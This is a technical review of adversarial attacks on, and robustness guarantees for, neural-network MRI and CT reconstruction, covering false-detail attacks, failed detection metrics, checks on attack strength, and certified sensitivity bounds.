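A noise-to-error curve would barely show this. A 256 × 256 image with a typical brightness of 0.3 has a norm of about 77, nearly all of it in the recorded frequencies. A spike of height 1, which turns one pixel from black to white, requires a perturbation of norm √(1/6) ≈ 0.41, or about 0.5% of the measurements. The resulting relative error is 1/77, or 1.3%. The error is 2.4 times the size of the perturbation, which is consistent with the theorem that bounds TV minimization's error by a constant times the noise.

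The argument assumes that the method fits the data exactly. If TV minimization is allowed to deviate from the data by the full size of e, the true image x is also a candidate and has a smaller total variation than x + δ, so the method would not return the full spike. Alaifari and colleagues tuned TV minimization to each noise level and still measured factors close to n/m. The proof therefore gives approximately the measured factor, although it does not fully describe the experiment.

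The guaranteed factor also falls for wider artefacts. It is n/(wm) for a block w pixels wide, which is only 1 for a six-pixel block under the 40-line mask. Alaifari and colleagues call the spikes toy artefacts that a practitioner might disregard.

Removing the spike can also be wrong. The perturbed measurements of x are exactly the ideal measurements of x + δ, so a method that removes a false spike must also remove a real one. Damping isolated bright pixels is sensible for images of ellipses, since the networks' training images contained no such pixels, but it would be dangerous for scans in which a tiny bright spot can be a symptom.

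### Drawing a false line

Two groups have aimed attacks at parts of real MRI scans, and both tested them on the U-Net and VarNet. Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues published the earlier attack in *Adversarial robustness of MR image reconstruction under realistic perturbations* (2022). According to Buğday and colleagues, it maximizes the error inside a chosen region, measured against an image from a complete scan. Such an attack can blur, distort or erase whatever is in the region, but the attacker does not choose what appears there.

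Buğday and colleagues did decide. They took the network's clean reconstruction f(y) and drew a short white line in its centre to get a target image t. Let the mask M be 1 on the region of the line and 0 elsewhere. Their attack minimizes

‖M ⊙ (f(y + e) − t)‖² / |M|  +  ‖(1 − M) ⊙ (f(y + e) − f(y))‖² / |1 − M|,

where |M| and |1 − M| are the numbers of pixels inside and outside the region. The first term rewards the false line, and the second penalizes any other change. Because each term is an average over its own pixels, the few pixels of the line carry as much weight as the rest of the image. The attack needs no complete scan for reference, and it would work in the same way with a different target. Buğday and colleagues suggest pasting a real meniscal tear into the image of a healthy knee.

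The next table compares images with and without the perturbation. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and patterns, and equals 1 for identical images. The inputs are zero-filled images, and their SSIM rounded to 1.00 in every row.

| Network and scans | PSNR of inputs | PSNR of reconstructions | SSIM of reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 55.6 dB | 34.2 dB | 0.95 |
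| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 50.4 dB | 28.5 dB | 0.82 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 61.7 dB | 26.0 dB | 0.68 |
| VarNet, multi-coil knee | 50.7 dB | 31.7 dB | 0.93 |
| VarNet, multi-coil brain | 60.1 dB | 41.7 dB | 0.98 |

For the U-Net on brain scans, the 35.7-decibel gap means that the typical pixel change, relative to peak brightness, was about sixty times larger after reconstruction than before.

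This gap does not measure whether the line appeared. If a false line made 40 pixels wrong by half the brightness range each and left the rest of a 320 × 320 image unchanged, the PSNR would be 40 decibels. A fully successful attack could have produced VarNet's 41.7 decibels on brain scans, even though that looks like the most robust result in the table. The U-Net's 26.0 decibels can only come from far more change than a short line would make.

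Buğday and colleagues took the small final value of the objective, almost always around 10⁻⁸ or less, as a sign of success. Whether 10⁻⁸ is small depends on the scale of the images. If the Fourier transform preserves lengths, limiting the change in every k-space entry to 10⁻⁶ also limits the root-mean-square change in the pixels of a single-coil image to 10⁻⁶. The perturbation was about 1% of the image, so typical pixel values must be around 10⁻⁴ or lower, and their squares around 10⁻⁸ or lower. A failed attack might therefore also end with an objective not far from 10⁻⁸.

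The example images are better evidence. In them, the attacks changed the shape of the knee joint and added what looked like extra sulci, the grooves in the surface of the brain. Much of this damage was outside the target region, although the attack's objective penalized changes there. Buğday and colleagues selected examples in which the attack had succeeded, so the images do not show how often it succeeds. They also marked the false structures themselves, and no radiologist tested whether the images would mislead a reader.

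### Image metrics as an alarm

Buğday and colleagues judged by eye that the false structures were less severe in brains than in knees for both networks. For the U-Net, however, both metrics in the table are worse for brains than for knees. A metric that averages over the image can therefore differ from a viewer's judgment even when the clean reconstruction is available for comparison.

A hospital has no clean reconstruction to compare with, so Buğday and colleagues also tested a check that doesn't need one. They reconstructed each scan with both TV minimization and the network, then computed the PSNR, the normalized root-mean-square error and the SSIM between the two results. If a false detail increased the disagreement, a threshold on one of these metrics could detect the attack. But the distributions for clean and attacked scans overlapped almost completely. The only partial exception was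 the SSIM for the U-Net on brain scans, whose distribution had an unusual peak near 0.1 but still overlapped too much to be reliable.

This failure is unsurprising. Suppose the network and TV minimization normally agree to within 30 decibels, a mean squared difference of 0.001. The 40-pixel line adds about 0.0001, which lowers the agreement to 29.6 decibels. Ordinary variation between patients would hide a change of 0.4 decibels.

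The test covers only metrics computed over the whole image, which dilute local errors. A check for the largest disagreement in any small patch would avoid this, although it might raise many false alarms wherever TV minimization blurs fine detail. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* also warns that root-mean-square error and SSIM can miss small false details, and measures errors inside a region of interest instead. This works well once somebody has picked the region. Buğday and colleagues did not train a network to detect the attacks, because they expected attackers to adapt to any such detector.

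### How far the results conflict with earlier findings

Buğday and colleagues write that their results contradict the resilience that Genzel and colleagues reported. The contradiction does not extend to Genzel and colleagues' main claim, a comparison with TV minimization, because Buğday and colleagues did not attack any classical method. They expected classical methods to be free of hallucinations and used TV minimization as a trusted reference. They ran it on the attacked scans but compared its images only with the networks' images, not with its own output on clean scans, so how much the attacks changed its images is unknown.

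The local attacks by Alaifari and colleagues come closest to the missing baseline, and they are evidence against the assumption that a classical method is a safe reference. However, the researchers used images of ellipses and counted any large change inside a disk as a success, so their results don't show how easily TV minimization could be made to draw a chosen line in an image of a knee.

Results conflict on how networks respond to small perturbations. On single-coil knee scans, the most comparable case, the pretrained U-Net's output changed by 17% on average, while the networks of Genzel and colleagues showed false vessels only under large perturbations.

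Training noise is one likely reason. Genzel and colleagues note that researchers usually make training data by deleting part of a complete scan. The target image then fits the remaining measurements exactly, so the network never learns to handle a mismatch. In Genzel and colleagues' digit test, an unrolled network trained without added noise (jittering) worked well until the perturbation reached about 15%, and then its error rose sharply.

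The sampling mask may matter as much. Genzel and colleagues used a mask of radial lines for their main knee experiment. When they switched to the original fastMRI set-up, which skips whole parallel lines of k-space, attacks caused visible line-shaped artefacts in the images from both Tira and TV minimization, even though the new mask kept more of k-space (about 23% instead of 17%). Skipping parallel lines brings image features with one orientation closer to the kernel, so a small change in the measurements can correspond to a large change in the image. If the pretrained networks used such masks, as is likely for fastMRI models, part of their fragility comes from the measurements and would also affect TV minimization.

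To separate these causes, somebody would have to run the false-line attack on networks trained with and without added noise, and on TV minimization, using the same masks and relative budget.

### A classifier behind the reconstruction

A reconstruction error that no human would notice can also do harm if another program reads the image. Genzel and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits as a toy model of automated diagnosis. They reconstructed each digit and passed the image to an ordinary convolutional classifier, which returned a probability for each of the ten digits. The attack changed the measurements, within an ℓ2 bound, to maximize the probability of the most likely wrong digit minus that of the right one. The attack's gradient therefore passed through both the classifier and the reconstruction method.

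For 50 digits, the accuracy was almost perfect under small perturbations and then fell to zero with every reconstruction method, including TV minimization. In the example that Genzel and colleagues show, the digit is still recognizable as a 9 in every reconstruction.

A stability guarantee for the reconstruction cannot prevent this. It limits how much the image changes, but even a small change can alter the classification of an image close to the classifier's decision boundary. The test therefore reveals a weakness of the classifier and is not evidence that TV minimization is unstable. Certifying a system for automated diagnosis still requires attacking the whole chain, because results for the reconstruction alone do not carry over to the full system.

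### False details without an attack

Reconstruction networks also produce false details from ordinary measurements. Buğday and colleagues reproduce an image from the 2020 fastMRI challenge in which a network added a sulcus that the patient did not have. In *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, of the US Food and Drug Administration, show a CT image in which a network that sharpens low-resolution scans added two loops of bowel and plaque-like features. They define a hallucination as a plausible error and note that a reader may be unable to find them all without a reference image, whereas the streaks and distortions of conventional methods are usually easy to recognize.

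Products in clinical use raise the same concern. Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, warn that very high acceleration can make lesions appear or disappear falsely. The most detailed figures come from a study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial reconstruction product from Siemens, by Hakim, Rohner and colleagues in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*. As quoted in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, the study found that accelerated scans matched or exceeded the image quality of standard scans for 95.7% of sequences (the separate series of images that make up an MRI examination), but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, often in the brainstem and deep grey matter. If both percentages refer to the same sequences, at least 80% of them had new artefacts even though their overall quality was no worse.

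In two patients, bright areas appeared in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, confirmed that there were no lesions. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* cites the study as evidence that hallucinations are not rare, but the 84.8% figure includes new artefacts of every kind, some of which probably have conventional causes. Siemens Healthineers states in its guidance that denoising can make known artefacts stand out more, and that some of them move to unexpected places at higher acceleration.

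A false detail in an ordinary scan shows that harmful errors can occur without an adversary. If the noise in that scan was within the perturbation budget, the error is also a lower bound on the worst-case error for that patient. In practice, though, nobody knows the exact true image or the size of the noise, so the observation cannot be placed precisely on a noise-to-error curve. It also may not reflect sensitivity to noise, because a network can fill in the wrong anatomy for the frequencies that the mask skipped and return the same image however the noise changes.

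If scans of 300 randomly chosen patients showed no false details, the rate of scans with false details would be below 1% with 95% confidence. That would be useful evidence about frequency, but it would not establish an upper limit on the error that the worst perturbation could cause in any of those 300 scans.

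## What agreement across test scenarios can show

Genzel and colleagues consider their search adequate even without a proof that it found the worst perturbations. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has an optimality certificate for the search.
2. In every scenario, attacks did more damage than random noise, and the gap looked similar.
3. A search that missed much of the possible damage would have produced a less consistent gap.
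4. The same search exposed a fragile network, which they had trained without noise.
5. It would therefore have exposed the other networks if they had been fragile.

They state points 1, 2 and 4 and call point 4 the more important reason. They don't state points 3 and 5, but the conclusion doesn't follow without something like them.

### How similar the gaps were

Point 2 can be checked against the averages that Genzel and colleagues published for four of their scenarios, which don't include CT. The table gives the relative errors of TV minimization and of their unrolled network at the largest noise level in each scenario.

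| Scenario and noise level | TV: attack / random noise | Ratio | Unrolled network: attack / random noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant signals, 6% | 17.2% / 9.7% | 1.8 | 16.4% / 5.3% | 3.1 |
| Handwritten digits, 10% | 50.9% / 34.2% | 1.5 | 18.1% / 7.3% | 2.5 |
| Ellipses, MRI, 8% | 20.7% / 5.5% | 3.8 | 19.0% / 2.5% | 7.6 |
| Knees, MRI, 2.5% | 13.0% / 8.7% | 1.5 | 9.2% / 7.2% | 1.3 |

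There is always a gap, but its size varies a lot. For the unrolled network, the ratio is 1.3 on knees and 7.6 on ellipses. Subtracting the errors instead of dividing them gives differences of 2 to 17 percentage points. Some of the variation in the ratio arises because both methods already have errors of 7–8% on the knee images without noise, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

Even a perfect search would not produce a constant gap. For a linear method with no error on clean data, the ratio of worst-case error to typical error under random noise ranges from 1, if the method amplifies all perturbations equally, to √m, if it responds to only one direction among m measurements. The ellipse scenario has 10,941 measurements, so √m is about 105. Nobody knows where in this range a trained network should fall, so a ratio of 7.6 could be correct or far too low.

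Point 3 is also doubtful, because a search can fall short by a similar amount in every test scenario. If it always found 60% of the largest possible error, the gaps would look as consistent as those from a perfect search.

If the search for adversarial perturbations often got stuck by bad luck, the errors would vary widely from image to image. At the 8% level, the unrolled network's error on 50 ellipse images averaged 19.0%, with a standard deviation of only 0.65 percentage points. This consistency makes bad luck an unlikely explanation for the small errors, but the search could still have a systematic weakness.

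### The network trained without noise

For point 4, Genzel and colleagues trained two versions of the unrolled network on handwritten digits, one with jittering and one only on noiseless measurements. They then attacked both versions on the same digit, a 3, and plotted noise-to-error curves. Without jittering, the error rose sharply at about 15% adversarial noise, while the version with jittering showed no such jump.

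They relate this to what researchers on inverse problems call an inverse crime, in which a method recovers images exactly from noiseless simulated data but is highly unstable. Similarly, in a CT experiment with 1% attacks, a U-Net trained without jittering turned almost imperceptible distortions in the filtered back-projection into visible ones, while a U-Net trained with jittering did clearly better.

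The experiment is a positive control. Without it, the small errors in the other tests could have come from a search that finds only small errors in every network. But the experiment has several limits.

This search found the blow-up at a 15% perturbation. A better search might have found it at a smaller one, so 15% is only an upper limit on where the blow-up begins. The averaged digit results end at 10%, and an evaluation that stopped there would probably have missed it.

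The experiment also covers only one kind of flaw. A network that has never seen noisy data probably overreacts to perturbations in many directions, so the gradient leads to damage from almost any starting point. The three-unit network from the section on certificates has a flaw in a region that the gradient doesn't lead to. The search by Genzel and colleagues could always find the first kind of flaw and still never find the second. So point 5 holds for flaws like the one they created, but there is no evidence that it holds for others.

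There was no similar control for TV minimization, so the TV ratios in the table may be too low.

### Where the false ellipses came from

Strong attacks on the networks put false ellipses into the images. The transfer test by Genzel and colleagues is evidence that these ellipses came from the perturbed data and not from the networks' training, which used only images of ellipses. When they gave TV minimization the MRI data that they had perturbed by 8%, the same ellipses appeared. TV minimization has no training images and is not biased toward ellipses, so the attack must in effect have added the measurements of extra ellipses to the scan.

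Perturbations made for TV minimization did not transfer to the networks. According to Genzel and colleagues, this is because attacks on TV minimization amplify its known flaws, such as flat steps and isolated dots, which networks do not share, while an attack on a network has to change what the data depict.

The transfer test is good evidence about the source of the ellipses, but much weaker evidence for the broader conclusion that Genzel and colleagues draw from it, that the networks have no undesired instabilities. The test can only explain damage from perturbations that the search found, so it cannot rule out a perturbation that the search missed and that harms only the network.

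The one-way pattern is not universal either. In low-dose CT, Gandikota and colleagues found that perturbations made for filtered back-projection and TV minimization transferred strongly to other methods, including the networks. When they computed a single perturbation for many scans, those made for the two classical methods again transferred best. Among the perturbations made for networks, those for iRadonMap transferred best, even to the classical methods. The transfer from filtered back-projection to FBP-Unet is easy to understand, because the network takes a filtered back-projection as input, and anything that spoils the input is likely to spoil the output. This does not explain the transfer to the other networks. Darestani and colleagues, by contrast, found that perturbations made for either a U-Net or ℓ1-minimization had only mild effects on the other.

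The studies differ in scanner, norm and training data, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Genzel and colleagues found that perturbations computed for TV minimization did not harm the networks, but they observed this on simulated images, and it may be specific to them.

### Ten results that may count as one

Suppose all ten networks in a study have a serious flaw, and the search misses it in any one network with probability 0.3. If the search fails independently on each network, the probability of ten clean results is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, so ten clean results would practically rule out the flaw. If the search fails for a single reason that applies to all ten networks, the probability of ten clean results is still 0.3. Someone who started with even odds that the networks were flawed should then still believe there is a 0.15/0.65, or about 23%, chance that they are.

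Real cases lie in between. Say there is a 10% chance that the search has a blind spot that covers every network, and that otherwise it misses each flaw independently with probability 0.22. The chance of missing the flaw in any one network is again about 0.3. The chance of missing it in all three of three networks is 11%, and in all ten of ten networks 10%, so testing more networks the same way after the third barely lowers the chance of missing it.

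Genzel and colleagues tested scenarios that differ widely in signal size and forward operator. If their search for adversarial perturbations had failed for only one type of measurement, the failure would probably have been visible in the results.

Much else was the same across the scenarios. All the reconstruction attacks used an ℓ2 budget and the Adam optimizer with a step size of 5. The networks were U-Nets, the closely related Tiramisu, or unrolled networks containing U-Nets, and all used ReLUs and small convolution filters. Standard training included jittering. Some networks also started from the trained parameters of others. For the knee images, the unrolled network began with the parameters of the post-processing U-Net. Because of these similarities, the results on more than 25 networks amount to far fewer than 25 independent tests of the search.

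Genzel and colleagues were surprised that training with Gaussian noise seemed to be enough to make reconstruction networks robust to attacks, because it is not enough for classifiers. Krainovic and colleagues recount that one group reported noticeable gains from training classifiers with noise, but that Carlini and Wagner re-evaluated the method and found the gains small compared with those from adversarial training. The same could happen in image reconstruction. It is less likely because reconstruction has no decision boundary, but only a different kind of test would settle the question.

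### Problems with a known answer

One such test is to run the search on a problem whose worst case is already known. The exact formula for linear methods provides many such problems, and Krainovic and colleagues worked out a particularly simple one.

They consider denoising, where A is the identity and the measurements are y = x + z. The signal x lies in a d-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space and has expected energy σ_c². The random noise z has expected energy σ_z², of which a share s² = σ_z²·d/n falls inside the subspace. An attacker may add any e with ‖e‖ ≤ ε. Their theorem states that, for large d, the linear method with the smallest robust risk projects y onto the subspace and multiplies the result by

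α = [σ_c² − εσ_c s / √(σ_c² + s² − ε²)] / (σ_c² + s²),

provided that ε² is below σ_c². If ε² is larger, the best linear method returns zero, because the attacker has enough energy to cancel the signal.

For any method of this form, the worst perturbation has a simple description: it points in the same direction as the error that the method makes without it. If that error is v, the worst-case error is ‖v‖ + αε. (The formula that Krainovic and colleagues print for the perturbation has the wrong sign on its signal term, which matters to anyone who wants to use it as a check.)

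With σ_c = 1, s = 0.2 and ε = 0.3, the best factor is α ≈ 0.902, and its robust risk is about 0.226. The factor that is best without an attacker is 0.962, and its robust risk is about 0.235. Because these risks are known, the researcher can tell that a search reporting 0.18 for either method is missing at least a fifth of the squared error.

Krainovic and colleagues trained a single linear layer on this problem, once with adversarial training and once with jittering at the strength given by their theory. The two methods gave identical robust risks, as predicted. For other linear forward operators, they have only a conjecture about the best method. In simulations of two such operators, with d = 50 and n = 100, adversarial training gave essentially the conjectured risk.

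Raj and colleagues ran a comparable check on their own training scheme. They trained a linear network to recover 20 values from 10 measurements after making two directions of A almost undetectable to the network. The learned matrix differed from the theoretical solution by 2.4%.

The denoising problem is an easy test, though. At e = 0 the gradient points along v, so the first step of an uphill search goes directly toward the maximum. Passing the test shows that the code is correct and the steps are long enough, but not that the search can handle saddles, local maxima or zero gradients.

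In a harder test, Krainovic and colleagues adversarially trained U-Nets, which are nonlinear and not covered by the theorem, to denoise photographs, and raised the perturbation budget past the signal energy. The U-Nets also switched to returning zero at about the predicted point. If the search had found much less damage than was possible, training would probably have favoured a nonzero image well beyond that point. The best jittering strength for the U-Net also followed the theoretical formula closely, with d set to 32,000 out of n = 49,152. However, photographs don't lie in a subspace of known dimension, so d is adjustable here and the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

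### Planted weaknesses

Known answers are rare for trained networks, but a researcher can create one by building a flaw into the network and checking whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a test of this kind for classifiers. For each input they

- draw random points well inside the perturbation budget and other random points on its edge;
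- keep all layers of the network except the last;
- train a new last layer to separate the inner points from the edge points;
- run the original attack on the modified network.

The test is valid only when the new layer separates the two groups perfectly. Every edge point is then a successful adversarial perturbation by construction, so an attack that finds none is too weak. The test also includes about as many random perturbations as the attack uses steps, to check whether chance alone would find the planted flaw.

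Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann's team broke the remaining two. An evaluation that fails the test is not good evidence that the defence is strong, but the failure does not prove that the defence is weak.

The idea should carry over to image reconstruction with one change. The last layer of a U-Net is usually a small convolution that treats every pixel alike and has too few parameters to respond to one chosen perturbation. The tester would have to attach a component that takes the network's internal features as input and adds a known error to the image when the input is near the edge of the perturbation budget. The size of that error is then a lower bound on the worst-case error, and the attack has to reach it.

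How well to hide the flaw is a matter of judgement. One can always plant a flaw that no practical search would find, as the three-unit network shows, and missing it would not show that an attack is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues keep the original layers so that the attack faces the same obstacles as in the real network, which seems a sensible compromise.

### More searches, and different ones

The easiest check is to increase the number of steps and restarts until the largest error stops growing. If it is still growing, the reported figure is too low. If it has levelled off, this search won't find a larger error, but a different search might.

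For classifiers, researchers commonly use AutoAttack, a package of several attacks that needs no manual tuning. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it is the standard tool of the main robustness benchmark, and its developers tested it on more than 50 models. A collection of attacks is most useful when its members fail for different reasons. A search that compares errors without computing gradients is slow, but it still works when gradients are masked. Ten variants of projected gradient ascent would be less informative because masked gradients could defeat them all. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that even tuning-free attacks are not guaranteed to work on every model.

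*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for classifier studies, recommends comparing attacks example by example and not only by their averages. This suits reconstruction well because the worst-case error is defined for each image separately. Suppose one search finds errors of 5 and 1 on two images, and another finds 1 and 5. Each search averages 3, but keeping the larger error for each image gives an average of 5, which is a better lower bound on the average worst-case error.

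Perturbations made for other models belong in the same pool. Testing each one takes one reconstruction and does not depend on the gradient of the method under test. The CT results of Gandikota and colleagues suggest starting with perturbations made for filtered back-projection, which is linear and easy to attack.

### Scoring a network with the attack it was trained on

Krainovic and colleagues also carried out the most systematic test of jittering. They trained U-Nets normally, with jittering, and with adversarial training to denoise photographs, remove a known blur from photographs, and reconstruct single-coil knee MRI scans with fourfold undersampling. About 34,000 training images came from photographs and about 31,000 from knee scans.

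| Task | Normal training | Jittering compared with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | fairly robust | equally robust, and more accurate without an attack |
| MRI | more sensitive | much better than normal training, but less robust than adversarial training |
| Deblurring | more sensitive | much better than normal training, but less robust than adversarial training |

In Krainovic and colleagues' examples, adversarial perturbations of about 5% of the measurement norm in MRI and 3% in deblurring visibly damaged the normally trained network's images. Jittering prevented most of this damage but made the images smoother. For denoising, normal training and jittering each took 3.0 hours of GPU time, compared with 9.7 hours for adversarial training with three ascent steps per example.

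These experiments support the jittering result of Genzel and colleagues with thousands of test images instead of one digit. They also qualify that result, since noise in training helps a great deal but doesn't always give the most robust network. Krainovic and colleagues mention a further exception from a 2022 study by Gandikota, Chandramouli and Moeller, in which a deblurring network trained with noise was still sensitive to ℓ∞ attacks.

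The scores are circular, however, because the same procedure, projected gradient ascent from e = 0, computes perturbations during adversarial training and measures the robustness of the finished networks. Training adjusts the network millions of times to make the result of this search small. It can do so by making the network robust or by making the search work badly on it, and the score is the same in both cases.

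The bias favours adversarial training, whose advantage over jittering in MRI and deblurring may therefore be partly an artefact. A different attack might shrink it. The denoising result is more reliable, because jittering matched adversarial training despite the bias. Jittering is not entirely free of the problem, since Krainovic and colleagues chose its strength by running the same attack on validation images, but tuning a single number leaves much less room to fit the network to the attack's weaknesses.

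Raj and colleagues avoided some of this circularity. They trained against perturbations from a second network but tested with projected gradient ascent, including at budgets they had not used in training. Their networks, which reconstructed digits and faces from at most about an eighth of the usual number of values, still had smaller worst errors than networks trained normally, with weight decay, or with a penalty designed to limit the Lipschitz constant. The gain is more credible because the search used to measure it played no part in training. However, both searches follow gradients of the same network under an ℓ2 budget, so they could miss the same harmful perturbations.

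A better design would hold back one attack, preferably of a different type, and use it only for the final scores. Another option is to bound the error from above. Van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues train reconstruction methods against worst-case changes in the data distribution and derive explicit upper bounds on the resulting risk. Such a bound may be loose, but a weak search cannot make it too low.

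## Proved and estimated bounds on a network's sensitivity

The network's Lipschitz constant L gives the simplest certified upper bound on the worst-case error. Since ‖f(y) − f(y′)‖ ≤ L‖y − y′‖ for any two inputs, every perturbation e of size at most η satisfies

‖f(Ax + e) − x‖ ≤ ‖f(Ax) − x‖ + ‖f(Ax + e) − f(Ax)‖ ≤ ‖f(Ax) − x‖ + Lη.

If a network has an error of 2 on clean data and a Lipschitz constant L of 3, an attack with a budget of 0.5 cannot raise its error above 3.5.

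Computing the first term, the error on clean data, requires the true image. Without that image, the certificate only guarantees that the output changes by at most Lη. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, notes that a classifier's certificate likewise guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A reconstruction network that erases a tumour from a clean scan may have a small L, in which case it will also erase the tumour under every small perturbation.

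A global L holds for every scan, including those of future patients, but researchers can measure the error on clean data only for their test images. They can therefore guarantee that a new patient's reconstruction will be stable, but not that it will be accurate.

How small L must be depends on the image. For example, a 256 × 256 image with brightness between 0 and 1 might have a norm of 77, and its measurements about the same norm. A 1% perturbation budget is then 0.77. Clipping the output to the valid brightness range already limits the error to √65,536 = 256, so an L above about 330 gives no tighter bound. Limiting the change in the output to 5% of the image's norm requires an L of 5 or less.

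### Multiplying the layers

The upper bound on L that takes the least computation is the product of the largest singular values of all the linear layers. L cannot exceed this product because a linear layer stretches a change in its input by at most a factor of its largest singular value, and a ReLU never enlarges a change.

The three-unit network from the section on certificates shows how loose such a bound can be. Its first layer computes y₁, −y₁ and u·y. A change in y₁ affects two of the three sums, so the layer's largest singular value is √2. The output weights are 1, 1 and 50, with a norm of 50.02. Multiplying the two gives a bound of about 70.7 on the Lipschitz constant, whose exact value is about 50.0, the slope where the third unit is active. With a perturbation budget of 1 and no error on clean data, both numbers are also upper bounds on the worst-case error. The true worst-case error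 is 5.01, and the attack found an error of 1.

The product is too large because it combines two worst cases that don't occur together. The first layer stretches changes in y₁ the most, but the large output weight belongs to the third unit, which those changes don't affect. In this network, dividing the first two sums by √2 and multiplying their output weights by √2 lowers the product to 50.04 without changing the function. The bound therefore depends on the choice of weights as well as on the function they compute.

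The exact constant is still ten times too large, for a different reason. The certificate applies the slope of 50 to the whole distance to the edge of the budget, but that slope holds only over the last tenth, after a perturbation has moved 0.9 along u.

The product becomes a looser bound as the network gets deeper, because the overestimates multiply. If each of 20 layers contributes a factor 1.4 times too large, the result is more than 800 times too large. Brau and colleagues note that the product is typically far too pessimistic for a network trained in the ordinary way. Such training does nothing to keep L small, so a better estimate of L would not make the network robust.

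### Following the perturbation through the network

Bound propagation starts from the inputs within the perturbation budget and works out the range of values each unit can take, layer by layer, through to the output.

In the three-unit network with a budget of 1, y₁ and −y₁ lie between −1 and 1, and u·y − 0.9 lies between −1.9 and 0.1. After the ReLUs, the first two units are each at most 1 and the third is at most 0.1. The output is therefore at most 1 + 1 + 50 × 0.1 = 7.

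This bound treats the units as independent, although y₁ and −y₁ cannot both equal 1. Verification tools keep track of such links by enclosing each ReLU in a triangle. If the input a of a ReLU lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit h, its output z satisfies

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ a,  z ≤ h(a − l)/(h − l).

For the first two units, the third inequality gives z₁ ≤ (1 + y₁)/2 and z₂ ≤ (1 − y₁)/2, so together they contribute at most 1. The third unit contributes at most 5 as before, so the bound falls to 6.

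A tool can close the remaining gap by splitting the problem into four cases, according to the sign of y₁ and whether the third unit is active. The network is linear in each case, and the largest of the four maxima is exactly 5.01.

| Method | Result for the three-unit network at a budget of 1 |
|---|---|
| Gradient search | at least 1 |
| Splitting into four cases | exactly 5.01 |
| Triangles | at most 6 |
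| Separate intervals | at most 7 |
| Exact Lipschitz constant | at most 50.0 |
| Product of layer norms | at most 70.7 |

With the triangles, finding the largest output becomes a linear program, which software can solve exactly. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) explain in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* that most efficient verifiers work with the dual problem instead, because linear programming software is too slow for large networks. Every allowed choice of the dual variables gives a valid bound, as with the number λ in the certificate for linear methods. Gradient steps tighten the bound, and evaluating it once takes about as much work as a pass through the network.

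Kotha and colleagues also used the property to be proved as an extra constraint. To show that no input violates the property, the tool can consider only inputs that would violate it, which narrows the ranges of the units. With this addition, α,β-CROWN verified more properties than before on several benchmarks, including one with a network of 167,000 neurons.

Set-based verification passes a whole set of images through the network at once. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) describes a set as one anchor image plus a weighted sum of generator images, with linear constraints on the weights. For example, a set in which one pixel can vary by up to 2 has one generator, which is 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere, with a weight between −2 and 2.

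A convolution maps such a set exactly to another set of the same kind. The method applies the convolution with its bias to the anchor and without the bias to each generator. When a value entering a ReLU can be either positive or negative, the exact method splits the set in two, so the number of sets can double with each such value. The approximate method adds a new variable for that value and keeps one set, which may be larger than necessary.

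Tran and colleagues verified VGG16 and VGG19, two large image classifiers, but only for small sets of inputs derived from known attacks. Finding the exact range of every value in just one 224 × 224 layer with 32 channels would take about ten hours if each linear program took a hundredth of a second, so they used quick estimates to avoid most of that work.

A reconstruction network is harder to verify. One 64-channel layer at 256 × 256 has 25 times as many ReLUs as the whole 167,000-neuron network. The perturbation also affects the whole input. In the MRI simulation by Genzel and colleagues, it has 21,882 real components, so an ImageStar would need that many generators. Storing them after that one layer would take 92 billion numbers, or about 370 gigabytes in single precision.

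The size of the output creates a further difficulty. A 320 × 320 knee image has 102,400 pixels, and these tools are best at bounding one linear function of the output at a time. Bounding each pixel separately and combining the bounds can overestimate the total change. For a method that simply returns its input image, an ℓ2 perturbation of size η can change any one pixel by η, so taking the square root of the summed squares gives a bound of 320η. The real maximum is η, because a perturbation that changes one pixel by η cannot change any others. Bounds on single pixels or small regions, which matter for false lesions, would be less affected.

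Kotha et al. and Tran et al. applied their methods to classifiers and controllers, so their results provide little evidence of how loose the bounds would be for a trained U-Net or VarNet.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomized smoothing doesn't require analyzing the network's internals. It replaces the original reconstruction method with one that runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and combines the outputs. The proof of stability applies to the combined output.

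*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) extended this idea from classifiers to networks with outputs such as images. The method makes noisy copies of the input by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each value, reconstructs each copy, and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the reconstructions.

The proof starts from a fact about Gaussian noise. If the reconstructions of noisy copies of y fall in some set with probability p, then those of y + e fall in the same set with a probability of at least

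Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖e‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Choose a radius R so large that the ball around the original centre still contains more than half of the reconstructions after any allowed perturbation. The perturbed input has its own smallest ball with at least half of them, and its radius is at most R. The two balls must overlap, since together they contain more than 100% of the probability. Their centres are therefore at most 2R apart.

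Finding the smallest ball is hard, so Kumar and Goldstein chose the reconstruction with the smallest median distance to the others as the centre, which weakens the guarantee from 2R to 3R. They used 10,000 noisy copies to find the centre and up to a million more to estimate R. The guarantee holds with 99% confidence. This means there is a 1% chance that the random draws produced a wrong bound, not that the bound fails for 1% of perturbations or patients.

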